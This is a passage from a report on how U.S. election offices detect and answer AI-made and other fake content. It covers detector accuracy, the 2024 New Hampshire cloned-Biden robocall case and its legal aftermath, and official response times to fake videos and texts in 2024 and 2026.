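The best image tool was quite good. On video, no commercial tool matched the crude rule. Of the two in the table, Hive Moderation missed two-thirds of the fakes, and AI or Not called more than half of the genuine videos fake. Older tools did worse, and one detector from a Defense Department research program labeled every fake video real. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 percent, but four of the tools Lin and colleagues tested scored below 65 percent on images.

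Even the best of these scores would look worse in an election office, where most suspect items may turn out to be genuine. If an office ran 100 suspect images through Reality Defender and ten were AI-made, then at the rates in the table the tool would catch nine of the ten fakes but also flag about 11 of the 90 genuine images. More than half of its alarms would be false. The true false-alarm rate could be much lower, because the table's figure is based on only 32 genuine images. But a clerk could not tell from a "fake" verdict alone whether the image was actually fake.

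Other tests had similar results. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that people had shared online and ran free, open-source detectors on them. The detectors' average score for telling real from fake was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on the academic datasets developers had used before. The best commercial image detector got 82 percent right on the same collection, and Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, got a free one to 81 percent by tuning it better. In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial tools typically did best, but some detectors that were good at ranking images from least to most suspicious still gave poor verdicts at their default settings, which a small office will almost certainly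 use.

Robocalls and voicemails are harder to check because phone networks compress sound and discard some of the detail that detectors use. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a simple detector on clean recordings and measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. The rate was 9.5 percent on clean recordings and 23.5 percent on a harder set, most of which had gone through phone networks or other compression. Part of the increase came from kinds of fakes that were not in the training data. Neural detectors do much better on clean recordings, but they also lose accuracy on phone audio.

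Compression can also make real speech look fake. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI-based compression methods, at low quality settings, made detectors less accurate, mainly on genuine recordings. Phone networks mostly use older methods, so the result may not apply to voicemail, but it is a reason for caution about any recording that has passed through several apps.

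### Refuting a fake without proving that AI made it

An office rarely needs to know whether AI made a recording. Voters need only the correct information, such as "There is no court order, and the polls close at seven," and the office can document both parts. Saying "This recording is AI-generated" requires forensic evidence that the office probably lacks. If it later turns out that a human impersonator made the recording, the office will have published a false statement, and in a close race the losing side will repeat that error for weeks. Proof that AI was involved may still be useful later to an investigator, or to a platform whose rules depend on it.

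Harris and colleagues tell offices to confirm that a video of an official is a manipulation before responding. They suggest running a detection tool and saving its report, without overstating what it shows. The tool they recommended, TrueMedia.org, closed in January 2025. Confirming first makes sense when a video shows an official taking a bribe, because what matters is whether it happened, but it wastes time when a video gives the wrong closing time, because the correct hours are the same whoever made the video.

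The guide also lists signs of a fake, such as lips out of step with the words, unnaturally smooth skin and a robotic voice. Obvious flaws can still expose a fake. But by February 2026 CivAI was warning that a year of rapid improvement had produced fakes that could fool even well-informed voters, so an official should not treat a lack of obvious flaws as evidence that a video is real.

### When the recording is genuine

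The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real recording as a fake. For example, during the canvass somebody might post audio of a deputy clerk telling a colleague to leave a tray of ballots until Thursday. The deputy doesn't remember saying it, and everyone in the office has had deepfake training, so the easiest reply is that AI made the recording. If the office says this and a second person who was in the room then releases the full version, in which the deputy explains that the tray is waiting for a signature check, the denial will make an innocent conversation look like proof of a cover-up.

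People sometimes call real material fake. The collection Lin and colleagues used includes authentic images that someone had falsely alleged to be deepfakes. Researchers have also run experiments about politicians who falsely claim that something is fake, but an honest official can make the same claim by mistake.

The safest course is to treat the official's denial as another claim to check, by finding out whether the deputy was at work that day, who else was there, and what the log for the tray shows. Someone other than the person in the recording should decide what the office says, and the county attorney or the state election office would be a sensible choice. While the office is checking the recording, it can truthfully say so and explain what happened to the tray. Detection software is a poor way to settle the question because some tools often flag genuine material.

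The published training gives staff little practice at recognizing genuine items, because the suspicious item in the guide's scenarios always turns out to be fake or malicious. A better drill would also include a real court order and a real voter whose ballot never came. Checking a voter's complaint need not be difficult. For the invented voters in the Arizona exercise, staff can look up the name and see if the ballot went out, and the same check works whether the caller is a person or a machine.

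### What the guides tell offices to prepare

Much of the written advice covers what to do before a fake appears. Harris and colleagues advise election offices to put all official information on a .gov domain, which only governments can use. In one of their scenarios, a fake website looks exactly like the county's but ends in .com. They also advise registering accounts on the major social media platforms, even ones the office doesn't plan to use, so that nobody else takes the name. Each account should link to the .gov site, because that link is better evidence that the account is official than a paid verification badge.

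Offices should also search for impostors regularly, ideally every day from the week before voting starts. Somebody in the office needs to know before the election who can edit the website. In a small county, that may be a contractor or an IT employee who may not be available on evenings or weekends.

The guide recommends that staff be able to post a message on the website and every official account in 30 minutes or less, and that they time themselves with a harmless message, such as a reminder of which accounts are official. This is one of the few time limits in the published advice, and it covers only posting. An office could meet it and still take a day to issue a denial, because deciding whether to answer and waiting for the attorney come first.

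Pre-written statements can shorten those earlier steps. The guide suggests preparing talking points, answers to common questions, recorded phone messages and election-day posts in advance. An office could also have its attorney approve a few denials with blanks in them, so nobody has to draft or review legal text on a Sunday night. One might give the correct voting day and hours, and another might say that no court has changed them. Where many voters speak another language, the office also needs translations or a translator who has agreed to work at short notice.

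Harris and colleagues also tell officials to introduce themselves to local reporters well before the election, so that a newsroom with a suspect recording calls the office before broadcasting it. Community groups, police and other county departments should know whom to call as well. When a fake does appear, officials should first take a few minutes to save links, screenshots and recordings, because the post may vanish.

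A playbook copied from 2024 needs new contacts. The guide refers officials to CISA and EI-ISAC, the network through which election offices shared threat reports. CISA has since pulled back from election security, and Norden told members of Congress in April 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had stopped funding EI-ISAC.

Newer advice often concerns the office's own use of AI. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) offers case studies and a checklist for offices that want to adopt AI tools. CivAI covers both fakes and offices' own use of AI. It tells election staff to double-check AI output before acting on it and to use business or government accounts rather than consumer ones. Double-checking is important when a chatbot drafts an office's denial, because a correction that gives the wrong poll closing time would be worse than no correction.

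### How many offices are ready

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many election offices have a procedure for AI fakes or have trained staff to use one. The nearest evidence is the Brennan Center for Justice's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), which 834 officials answered in January and February. Forty-six percent wanted government guidance on how to use AI in running elections, up from 31 percent two years earlier. But guidance on using AI isn't the same as guidance on fakes, and officials who want more guidance may already have some.

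Sixty-three percent worried that AI would make their jobs harder or more dangerous, and 74 percent worried about false information online. Only 16 percent used AI at work, most often to draft social media posts and make graphics. Eighty-three percent said government guidance on emerging security threats would help them, but 75 percent had received nothing extra from state or local government to make up for federal cuts.

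The survey also found that 71 percent had planned for at least one possible disruption, but its examples included demands for access to voting machines and changes at the Postal Service. An office could be in that 71 percent without having discussed a cloned voice. The Brennan Center weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, but fewer than one in ten of the invited officials responded, and those who did may be more interested in security than the rest.

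Arizona State University runs the main training program that came out of the Arizona exercise. Its AI and elections clinic holds one-day bootcamps, which had drawn officials from more than 20 states by the time of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Honorable Mention for Innovations or New Practices in Election Administration*. A session in Chicago covered deepfakes and election security, and teams built AI tools for their own offices, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), which hosted it. Michael Moore, the security chief in Fontes's office, led part of the session.

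These sessions are small. The second bootcamp had over 50 officials, according to *AI + Elections Bootcamps*, a page from the Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory, the university lab that runs the clinic. Even 100 bootcamps of that size would train about one person for every two of the country's roughly 10,000 election jurisdictions. Norden said in 2024 that the organizers had written the guide because they could not train officials in all 50 states before November.

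Online material can reach more people. CivAI's article links to demonstrations that show officials how little effort an attack takes, including one that generates the fake parking post and another that writes a personalized phishing email. The Arizona State lab also has an exercise, *Don't Fall for the AI Fake*, with ten situations involving cloned voices, faked video and edited footage aimed at election offices. A clerk with no travel budget could work through it with her deputy in the office.

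## The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire, January 2024

Five weeks after the Arizona exercise, New Hampshire faced a real case of voice cloning. On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of phones received calls in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's advised people not to vote on Tuesday. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had arranged the calls. Investigators later obtained emails, texts and call records that can be used to time each official response.

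According to Holly Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), at Biden's request, had taken away the state's traditional early place in the primary calendar. New Hampshire voted early anyway. Biden stayed off the ballot, and his supporters ran a write-in campaign. On 5 January a DNC committee told the state party in a letter that it should "educate the public" that the primary was meaningless. Three days later John Formella, the state's attorney general, ordered the committee to stop (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Unlawful Voter Suppression Cease-and-Desist Order*, 2024). His letter called the committee's statements "false, deceptive, and misleading" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The dispute came up again at Kramer's trial.

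### A voice in 76 minutes

According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)'s *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote on Friday to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He wanted a Sunday-night robocall to perhaps 25,000 people. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions in a cloned Biden voice, made with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

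Geoffrey Starks, then an FCC commissioner, said the fake had required only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150. The $150 covered the voice but not the calls, which Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting to place.

The recording reminded listeners of Tuesday's primary and claimed that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary. It then said "What a bunch of malarkey," a phrase Kramer included because people associate it with Biden. It told listeners to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. The recording never said outright that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November, but "save your vote" implies it.

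Kramer also wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and a number that belonged to somebody connected to the write-in campaign. He found the campaign's treasurer in its federal filings. Fortune (2024) identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The calls appeared to come from her personal cell phone, and a sentence at the end told people to call the same number to get off the list.

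Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday and to play the message to answering machines as well as to people. The company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12. That figure comes from its answer to an FCC subpoena, so it is more reliable than the estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 that circulated two weeks later.

### Why the caller ID looked trustworthy

Since 2021, the FCC has required phone companies to vouch for the numbers on the calls they carry, to make caller ID spoofing harder. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature with one of three ratings. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A C means it has no relationship with the caller, which is common for calls from abroad. The recipient's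 phone company receives the signature with the call and uses the rating, among other things, to decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls on the network and gave each an A-level caller ID attestation. Its customer was Life Corporation, which shares ownership with Voice Broadcasting and supplied the lines and equipment. Neither company had the right to use Sullivan's number. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo had relied on a one-page form from July 2021 in which Life certified that it would check the right to use numbers itself. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had applied the rating by mistake. Five weeks later, it claimed that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Publicly, Lingo maintained that it had followed all the rules.

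The FCC concluded that the A rating had made the calls less likely to be stopped or flagged, as the system is designed to do. But nobody has estimated how many calls a B rating would have stopped. The A rating also cannot explain how all the calls got through, because by the FCC's count more than half reached the network through other companies, whose ratings the agency did not report. Shortly before the FCC published its findings, Lingo raised its own figure to 13,235 calls, more than the FCC's total of 9,581 for the whole campaign. The agency had no time to check the new figure and was still using its own in September.

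### The denial on Monday morning

At about 6:17 on Sunday evening, a man phoned Sullivan about a "political call" he had just received from her number. She dismissed it. By eight, while she was out at dinner, she had received ten more calls from strangers. She called one back, and a woman told her that President Biden had called. Sullivan went home and spent the evening trying to correct the message. At 9:11 on Monday morning, she emailed the attorney general's office.

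Formella's office issued its denial the same morning, according to NBC10 Boston. The denial came no more than 18 hours after the first calls, and probably within three hours of Sullivan's email. The longest delay was the 13 hours between her discovery and her report. The FCC does not explain that gap, but many government offices have nobody to take such a report on a Sunday night. A playbook could shorten the gap at little expense by giving campaigns and party officials an after-hours phone number.

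The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), a statement of a few paragraphs, told voters to disregard the message "entirely" and that voting in the primary would not stop them from voting in November. It said more cautiously that the voice appeared to be artificial "based on initial indications". It also asked anyone who had received the call to email the date, time and content, which would help investigators trace it.

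The White House confirmed on Monday that Biden had not recorded the message. The office was right not to wait for proof of how Kramer had made the recording, because two weeks later the state still could not confirm press reports that the voice came from ElevenLabs software.

The state was also lucky to hear about the calls quickly. Kramer had sent the complaints to an experienced politician who knew whom to contact, and he told investigators he had picked her number because he knew she "would blow it up". If he had used a number nobody answered, the first report would have had to come from a suspicious voter. The use of Biden's voice also made the story national news, and NBC, CBS, ABC and CNN all covered it that Monday, whereas a fake in a county clerk's voice would probably reach one local station.

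The denial was public for most of a day before polling places opened on Tuesday morning, about as much time as an office can hope for when a fake appears two days before a vote. We don't know whether it kept anyone from staying home. The state did not yet know whom Kramer had called, so it could not contact those voters directly and had to rely on the press. Sullivan, the White House and the television networks were correcting the message at the same time, so it is hard to attribute any effect to one of them.

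The election result doesn't show the effect of the calls either. Biden won "by a landslide" (The Washington Times, 2024), and he would have won even if all 9,581 calls had each kept a supporter at home. Because states record who votes, a researcher could compare turnout among the people on Kramer's list who got a call with turnout among similar voters who did not, but nobody appears to have done this. The case shows that a state can respond quickly, but not how many votes a quick response saves, which is what would matter in a race with a margin of a few hundred.

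### Tracing the calls

Everything after Monday's denial took much longer.

| Date | Response | Time since the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2024 | Attorney general tells voters to disregard the message | Under 18 hours |
| 6 February 2024 | State names Life Corporation, and authorities order it and Lingo to stop | 16 days |
| 8 February 2024 | FCC rules on AI voices in calls | 18 days |
| 23 May 2024 | State announces Kramer's indictment, and FCC proposes two fines | 123 days |
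| 21 August 2024 | Lingo settles with the FCC for $1 million | 213 days |
| 26 September 2024 | FCC fines Kramer $6 million | 249 days |
| 29 May 2025 | Court approves a judgment against two of the companies | 494 days |
| 13 June 2025 | Jury acquits Kramer | 509 days |
| 20 November 2025 | Court enters a civil judgment against Kramer | 669 days |

Kramer had wrongly assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Spoofing changes the number that the recipient sees, but each phone company still has a record of who handed it the call. Tracers start with the recipient's company and follow these records back to the company that put the call on the network, then ask that company who its customer was.

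In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies chosen by the FCC, traces such calls. YouMail and Nomorobo, two services that screen robocalls, helped New Hampshire identify the calls, and the state asked the group to trace them. The group's answer to an FCC subpoena is dated 31 January, ten days after the calls. The trace led to Lingo, which identified Life.

On 6 February Formella named Life and Walter Monk as the source, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). His office ordered Life to stop breaking the state's voter suppression law and subpoenaed records. A task force of state attorneys general also wrote to the company. The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to Lingo, which had already cut off Life's service after learning of the investigation.

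Along with its letter, the FCC issued a public notice telling all phone companies in the country that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without legal risk if Lingo did not deal with its illegal robocalls within 48 hours. Blocking is a serious threat to a phone company and takes effect much sooner than a fine. But it could only prevent future calls, because Kramer's calls had ended two weeks earlier.

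Life's answer to the FCC's subpoena, dated 7 February, also identified Kramer as the client. The public learned his name on 23 February, when the magician told NBC News that he had made the recording, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. This was fast for such an investigation, but it came a month after the primary, by which time officials in many states could have certified a result.

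### The ruling on AI voices

On 8 February the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Such calls generally need the recipient's consent unless an exemption applies. The ruling confirmed that callers cannot avoid the existing restrictions by arguing that a cloned voice is not "artificial". Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, said the ruling gave state attorneys general the right to pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

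The ruling made little difference to Kramer's case because his message was a recording, which the law already covered. It matters more for software that talks with voters live instead of playing a recording.

Kramer has claimed credit for the FCC's ruling that AI voices count as "artificial", arguing that the rules would never have changed without him. The FCC had opened the proceeding in 2023, before his calls, so at most he sped it up. The ruling may carry less weight in court now, because the Supreme Court has recently reduced the deference that judges owe to the FCC's reading of the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). A defendant could ask a judge to decide the question afresh, though it would be hard to argue that an AI voice isn't artificial.

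### The charges and the fines

The state and the FCC acted together on 23 May. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 voters in four counties. The FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo.

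Neither fine depended on the use of AI. The FCC pursued Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids callers to display a false number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. That law would also have applied if Kramer had hired a human impressionist, although the FCC cited his misuse of AI as one reason for a larger penalty. The FCC started from $1,000 per call, doubled that because his conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious, and multiplied it by the 3,000 calls its staff had individually checked.

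The FCC proposed fining Lingo $1,000 for each of 2,000 wrong ratings. Commissioner Brendan Carr, who later became the FCC's chairman, supported the proposal but worried that the agency might be creating new obligations through a fine instead of a rule. Lingo settled on 21 August for $1 million, half the proposed amount. It also promised to verify its customers' identities more thoroughly and to follow strict rules for vouching for caller IDs.

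Kramer confirmed receiving notice of the proposed fine but offered no defense. The FCC adopted the full $6 million fine on 26 September, with one commissioner dissenting, and published the order four days later.

### Why the jury acquitted Kramer

Kramer went on trial in Belknap County in June 2025 on 11 counts of each offense. He admitted arranging the calls, but the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts on 13 June.

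Jurors do not have to give reasons, so the best guide to their thinking is the defense they heard. On the felony counts, Kramer's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the DNC had never sanctioned the primary and it was a meaningless straw poll. On the misdemeanors, they pointed out that the recording never mentioned Biden's name and that Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer concluded that the jurors "apparently agreed". Ramer's *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* shows that whether the state had really held its primary was already a prominent question on the opening day.

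The straw-poll argument depended on an unusual dispute that is unlikely to arise in a general election, but the impersonation argument could easily come up again. New Hampshire's law punished a caller who "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office", wording that fits a person who gives a false name. A caller using a cloned voice does not need to give a name, because listeners recognize the voice. Many states have since passed laws aimed at deepfakes.

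Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. Campaigns were asking him about it, he worried that it was unregulated, and he decided that the calls would be "my one good deed this year". He had earlier compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. He told the jury that he had no regrets and was confident he had broken no law, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden says he has no regrets* (2025). Prosecutor Brendan O'Donnell described the calls as "a brazen attack on the integrity" of the primary.

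Kramer's behavior at the time is hard to reconcile with an intent to warn the public. On Monday morning he texted the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". The magician said that Kramer had also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer kept quiet for five weeks, until after the magician had gone public. Someone staging a demonstration would normally reveal it, preferably before the polls opened. But someone set on secrecy would probably not have directed angry voters to a well-connected Democrat. Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but both Kramer and the campaign denied that the campaign knew of the calls, and investigators published no evidence that it did.

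His motive may not have decided the case. The felony law covers anyone who knowingly tries to deter a voter by deception, whatever their larger purpose. A jury following that law could have believed he meant well and still convicted him, so the argument about the status of the primary more likely explains the verdict.

### The unpaid fine

The $6 million was due within 30 days of the order's publication. After the verdict, Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay, and he was still refusing in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

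Kramer may never have to pay his FCC fine. In June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by AT&T and Verizon to the way the FCC fines companies. *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) upheld the system by eight votes to one, but only because such a fine does not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize money or charge interest on the unpaid sum. It can ask the Justice Department to sue, which the department must do within five years of the order, in Kramer's case by September 2029. If the department sues, a jury hears the evidence from the beginning, and the FCC's findings do not bind the jury.

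The Justice Department does not appear to have sued Kramer. It has won such cases before, including a judgment of nearly $10 million against Scott Rhodes, another caller whom the FCC had fined for spoofing, according to the department. The evidence against Kramer is strong, since he told investigators on tape that he chose Sullivan's number deliberately. But the government would have to persuade jurors that he meant to defraud or harm someone, and his claim that he meant the calls as a warning would be more relevant in that trial than it was in New Hampshire. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the department may also weigh its resources and unrelated policy priorities. Loyaan Egal, one of the firm's writers, headed the FCC's enforcement bureau when it pursued Kramer and Lingo.

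### The League of Women Voters' suit

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages people to vote, sued without waiting for the government. On 14 March 2024, its national and New Hampshire organizations and three voters who had received the call filed a federal lawsuit against Kramer, Lingo and Life. They added Voice Broadcasting as a defendant in May. They sued under the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing voters; the Telephone Consumer Protection Act; and two New Hampshire laws about political calls.

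In April 2024 the plaintiffs asked the court to bar the defendants from running similar calls before the November election. The court denied the request in March 2025, more than four months after the election. According to the League of Women Voters, it found that the plaintiffs faced no immediate danger of irreparable harm and that their request was too vague. The same week, the judge refused to dismiss the case against Life and Voice Broadcasting and ruled that a deepfake robocall could amount to an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

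Lingo left the suit in March 2025 after settling with the plaintiffs. The League of Women Voters announced in *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* that on 29 May 2025 the court approved a consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement, with Life and Voice Broadcasting. The two companies agreed to a compliance plan to keep similar misleading robocalls off their systems.

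Kramer never answered the suit, so the plaintiffs won by default. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, October 2025) found him liable on all four claims. His acquittal did not help him, because a civil plaintiff needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The magistrate calculated damages of $2,500 for each of the three voters and tripled that to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The district judge entered judgment on 20 November, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* by Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the plaintiffs.

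All three voters had recognized the fake and voted anyway. The court could still award damages because the laws punish the attempt and the illegal call itself. Their experience is weak evidence about the other recipients, since people who see through a fake are more likely than others to sue over it.

The default judgment is a weaker precedent than the League suggested in calling it critical, because the court accepted the plaintiffs' facts as true with nobody there to dispute them. The magistrate also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree. The March ruling against the two companies is more useful to future plaintiffs because lawyers argued both sides.

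Kramer planned to defy this judgment too, according to Insurance Journal. The $22,500 he owes the voters is far less than the FCC's fine, but unlike the fine, it is already an enforceable court judgment. The judge also permanently banned him nationwide from running deceptive robocalls that intimidate or coerce voters. If he does it again, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to hold him in contempt without waiting for the Justice Department.

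## How fast officials answered fakes in 2024 and 2026

New Hampshire's attorney general answered the Biden calls in less than 18 hours, even though they went out on a Sunday night. Whether that was fast depends on how quickly other officials have responded and how quickly false content reaches people. Three cases from the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign and three from 3 November 2026, the day of the midterms, help answer this. In one of the 2026 cases there was no fake, but people made up stories about why ballot scanners had broken down.

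Response time is the time from an item's first known appearance to the first official denial. Both moments are hard to pin down. People who post fakes often delete them, which removes the best evidence of when they appeared, and official statements usually carry a date but no hour. Several of the times below are therefore upper limits, and the real ones may be much shorter. The sample is also biased because it excludes fakes that no official noticed.

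### How quickly people see a post

*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the view counts of tweets over time. The median tweet received half of its eventual views within about 80 minutes of posting. On average, views came in fastest 72 seconds after posting, and after 24 hours about 95 percent of tweets were gaining no meaningful number of new views.

If a post's remaining views halve every 80 minutes, seven-eighths of its audience has already seen it when a denial comes four hours later, and 98 percent has seen it after eight hours. These figures are rough because views of real tweets don't fall off this neatly, but they suggest that a same-day denial is slow by the standards of social media.

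Officials have longer to answer a successful rumor, because people copy and repost it, and each copy begins circulating anew. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018) that true stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Shao and colleagues estimated in *Hoaxy* (2016) that the sharing of fact-checks typically trailed the sharing of misinformation by 10 to 20 hours. These studies predate X's current feed, and none of them looked at election offices.

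A denial issued several hours after a fake appears is too late for most people who saw the original post. It may still reach other people before they see copies, and reporters before they decide that evening whether to cover the story.

### Torn ballots in Bucks County

The video of a man tearing up Trump ballots appeared on Thursday 24 October 2024, 12 days before the election. Bucks County published its denial the same day. *Board of Elections Issues Bipartisan Statement on Fake Ballot Video* (2024) said the video had circulated "this afternoon".

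The press-release service that distributed the statement stamped it 15:03 without a time zone. The stamp can't be in Universal Time, because that would put the denial before noon in Pennsylvania. If it is in a mainland U.S. time zone, the statement went out between about 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. in Bucks County. Assuming the video appeared no earlier than noon, the board answered it within about three hours if the stamp is in Eastern time, which is most likely, or within about six if it is in Pacific time.

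The board recognized the fake by its envelope and other materials. Its statement also said it had reported the video to the district attorney, the state attorney general, the FBI and the Pennsylvania Department of State. The board's three members, who come from both parties, condemned the video together.

On Friday, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published a joint statement with the FBI and CISA (ODNI, 2024). The agencies judged that Russian actors had made and amplified the video. To show the video was fake, they only noted that local election officials had already debunked it. They based the attribution on unpublished information and the past behavior of Russian influence actors, including earlier videos. The attribution took about a day, similar to the 27 hours officials needed to trace the Proud Boys emails to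 Iran in 2020.

The video kept circulating after the denial. *Fact Check* (2024), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, reports that the original post was gone but that copies remained. One, posted on X on 25 October, the day after the county's statement, was still up at 4:24 p.m. Eastern time that day.

The video was staged, with a performer and imitation ballots. Federal officials said Russian actors had "manufactured" it, a word that would also cover AI, but neither they nor the county said AI was used.

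### The supposed Haitian voter in Georgia

A 20-second video began circulating on X on the afternoon of 31 October. According to ABC News' *US officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia*, a man who called himself a Haitian immigrant said he intended to vote for Kamala Harris several times, in two counties. He held up several Georgia IDs with different names and addresses.

Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, called the video "obviously fake" that night, in less than 12 hours, and guessed that Russian trolls had made it. ODNI, the FBI and CISA agreed in a second joint statement on Friday 1 November (ODNI, 2024).

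The Bucks County case probably made Raffensperger more confident. In their statement of 25 October, the agencies had told the public to expect more Russian videos before the election, so when one arrived six days later, a state official could recognize the type without waiting for an investigation. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, said the video's style and the way it spread resembled the work of a known Russian network.

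Anyone with access to voter records could test the story by checking the IDs. The Associated Press checked the details on two of them and found that they matched no registered voter in either county the man had named. A secretary of state's office, which keeps the statewide voter roll, can do the same check in minutes. It would show that nobody could have used those two IDs to cast the votes he described, though it wouldn't identify him.

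The post that had popularized the video was gone by Friday morning, but copies were still spreading widely with captions that presented the video as proof of fraud. Like the Bucks County video, it had a performer and props, and officials did not mention AI.

### Videos in the FBI's name

Another group of fakes used the FBI's name and seal. PolitiFact's *The FBI apprehended groups for ballot fraud?* traces one to an X post of Friday 1 November 2024. In the video, a narrator claims that the bureau has caught "three linked groups" rigging early voting with mail ballots. The FBI said the next day that this video and another, about Harris's husband, were not its own. X suspended the account on Sunday.

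CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, describes the ballot video as a voice over still photographs, some showing people in FBI shirts. Software can generate a voice like that, or a person can record one in a few minutes. The FBI did not say which method was used, and it did not need to, because it knew what it had published.

More fakes followed, including a written statement that urged the media and bloggers not to publish information about attacks on polling places, according to PBS's *FBI issues warning about false videos impersonating the agency pushing election disinformation* (2024). Another was a video that told schools to suspend classes until 11 November because of the risk of shootings and riots. OPB's *FBI warns fake videos impersonating the bureau are pushing false election claims* (2024) describes a video claiming that the FBI had received 9,000 complaints about voting machines.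 The FBI gave nearly the same answer each time, saying that the item was not authentic, was not from the FBI, and had false contents. A standard denial like this takes little time to draft or approve.

In a third joint statement on 4 November, published by ODNI (2024), the agencies warned that Russia in particular was running further operations, which they expected to intensify through election day. The Washington Times (2024) reports that on election day the FBI disowned a fabricated news clip in which the bureau advised Americans to "vote remotely" because of a terrorist threat to polling places. Voters can't cast a ballot remotely on election day, except in a few special cases, so anyone who took the advice would probably have missed the chance to vote.

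The FBI detected the clip and denied it on the same Tuesday. That would be a good response time for a story about fraud, but when a message keeps people away from the polls, the hour of the denial matters more than the date. A denial at 10 a.m. could still have reached most of the people the clip had frightened, but one at 8 p.m. would have come after polls closed in much of the East.

Only the FBI knew whether it had issued these videos, so no county could have answered them with the same authority. A county could still have responded to the claims about voting by saying that its polling places were open and that it had received no warning from the FBI.

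### False texts in Fulton County

On the day of the 2026 midterms, voters in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, received text messages about changes to their polling places. County officials said the county had not sent them, according to AP's *FACT FOCUS* (2026). Election watchdogs told the AP they did not know who was responsible or whether the texts were meant to deceive voters.

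The texts in Fulton County may not have been deliberate, since groups that work from old phone lists and polling place data could easily send such texts by accident. A man in Texas received a text reminding his grandfather, who had been dead for 16 years, to vote. On 4 November he posted it as proof that his grandfather was still registered in Humble, near Houston. CCTV News' *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's roundup of American election rumors, reports that fact-checkers found a living voter of the same name, in his forties, in the county's registration records. An outside group had sent the text to the wrong phone.

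The county could deny sending the texts without knowing any of this. By 2:34 p.m. officials were urging people to verify where they voted, Charles (2026) reported in *Here We Go Again* for the conservative site Townhall. Raffensperger's warning was on the air by 4:38 p.m., according to 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026). He said a few voters had reported misleading texts and sent people to the state's My Voter page, which shows each voter's polling place.

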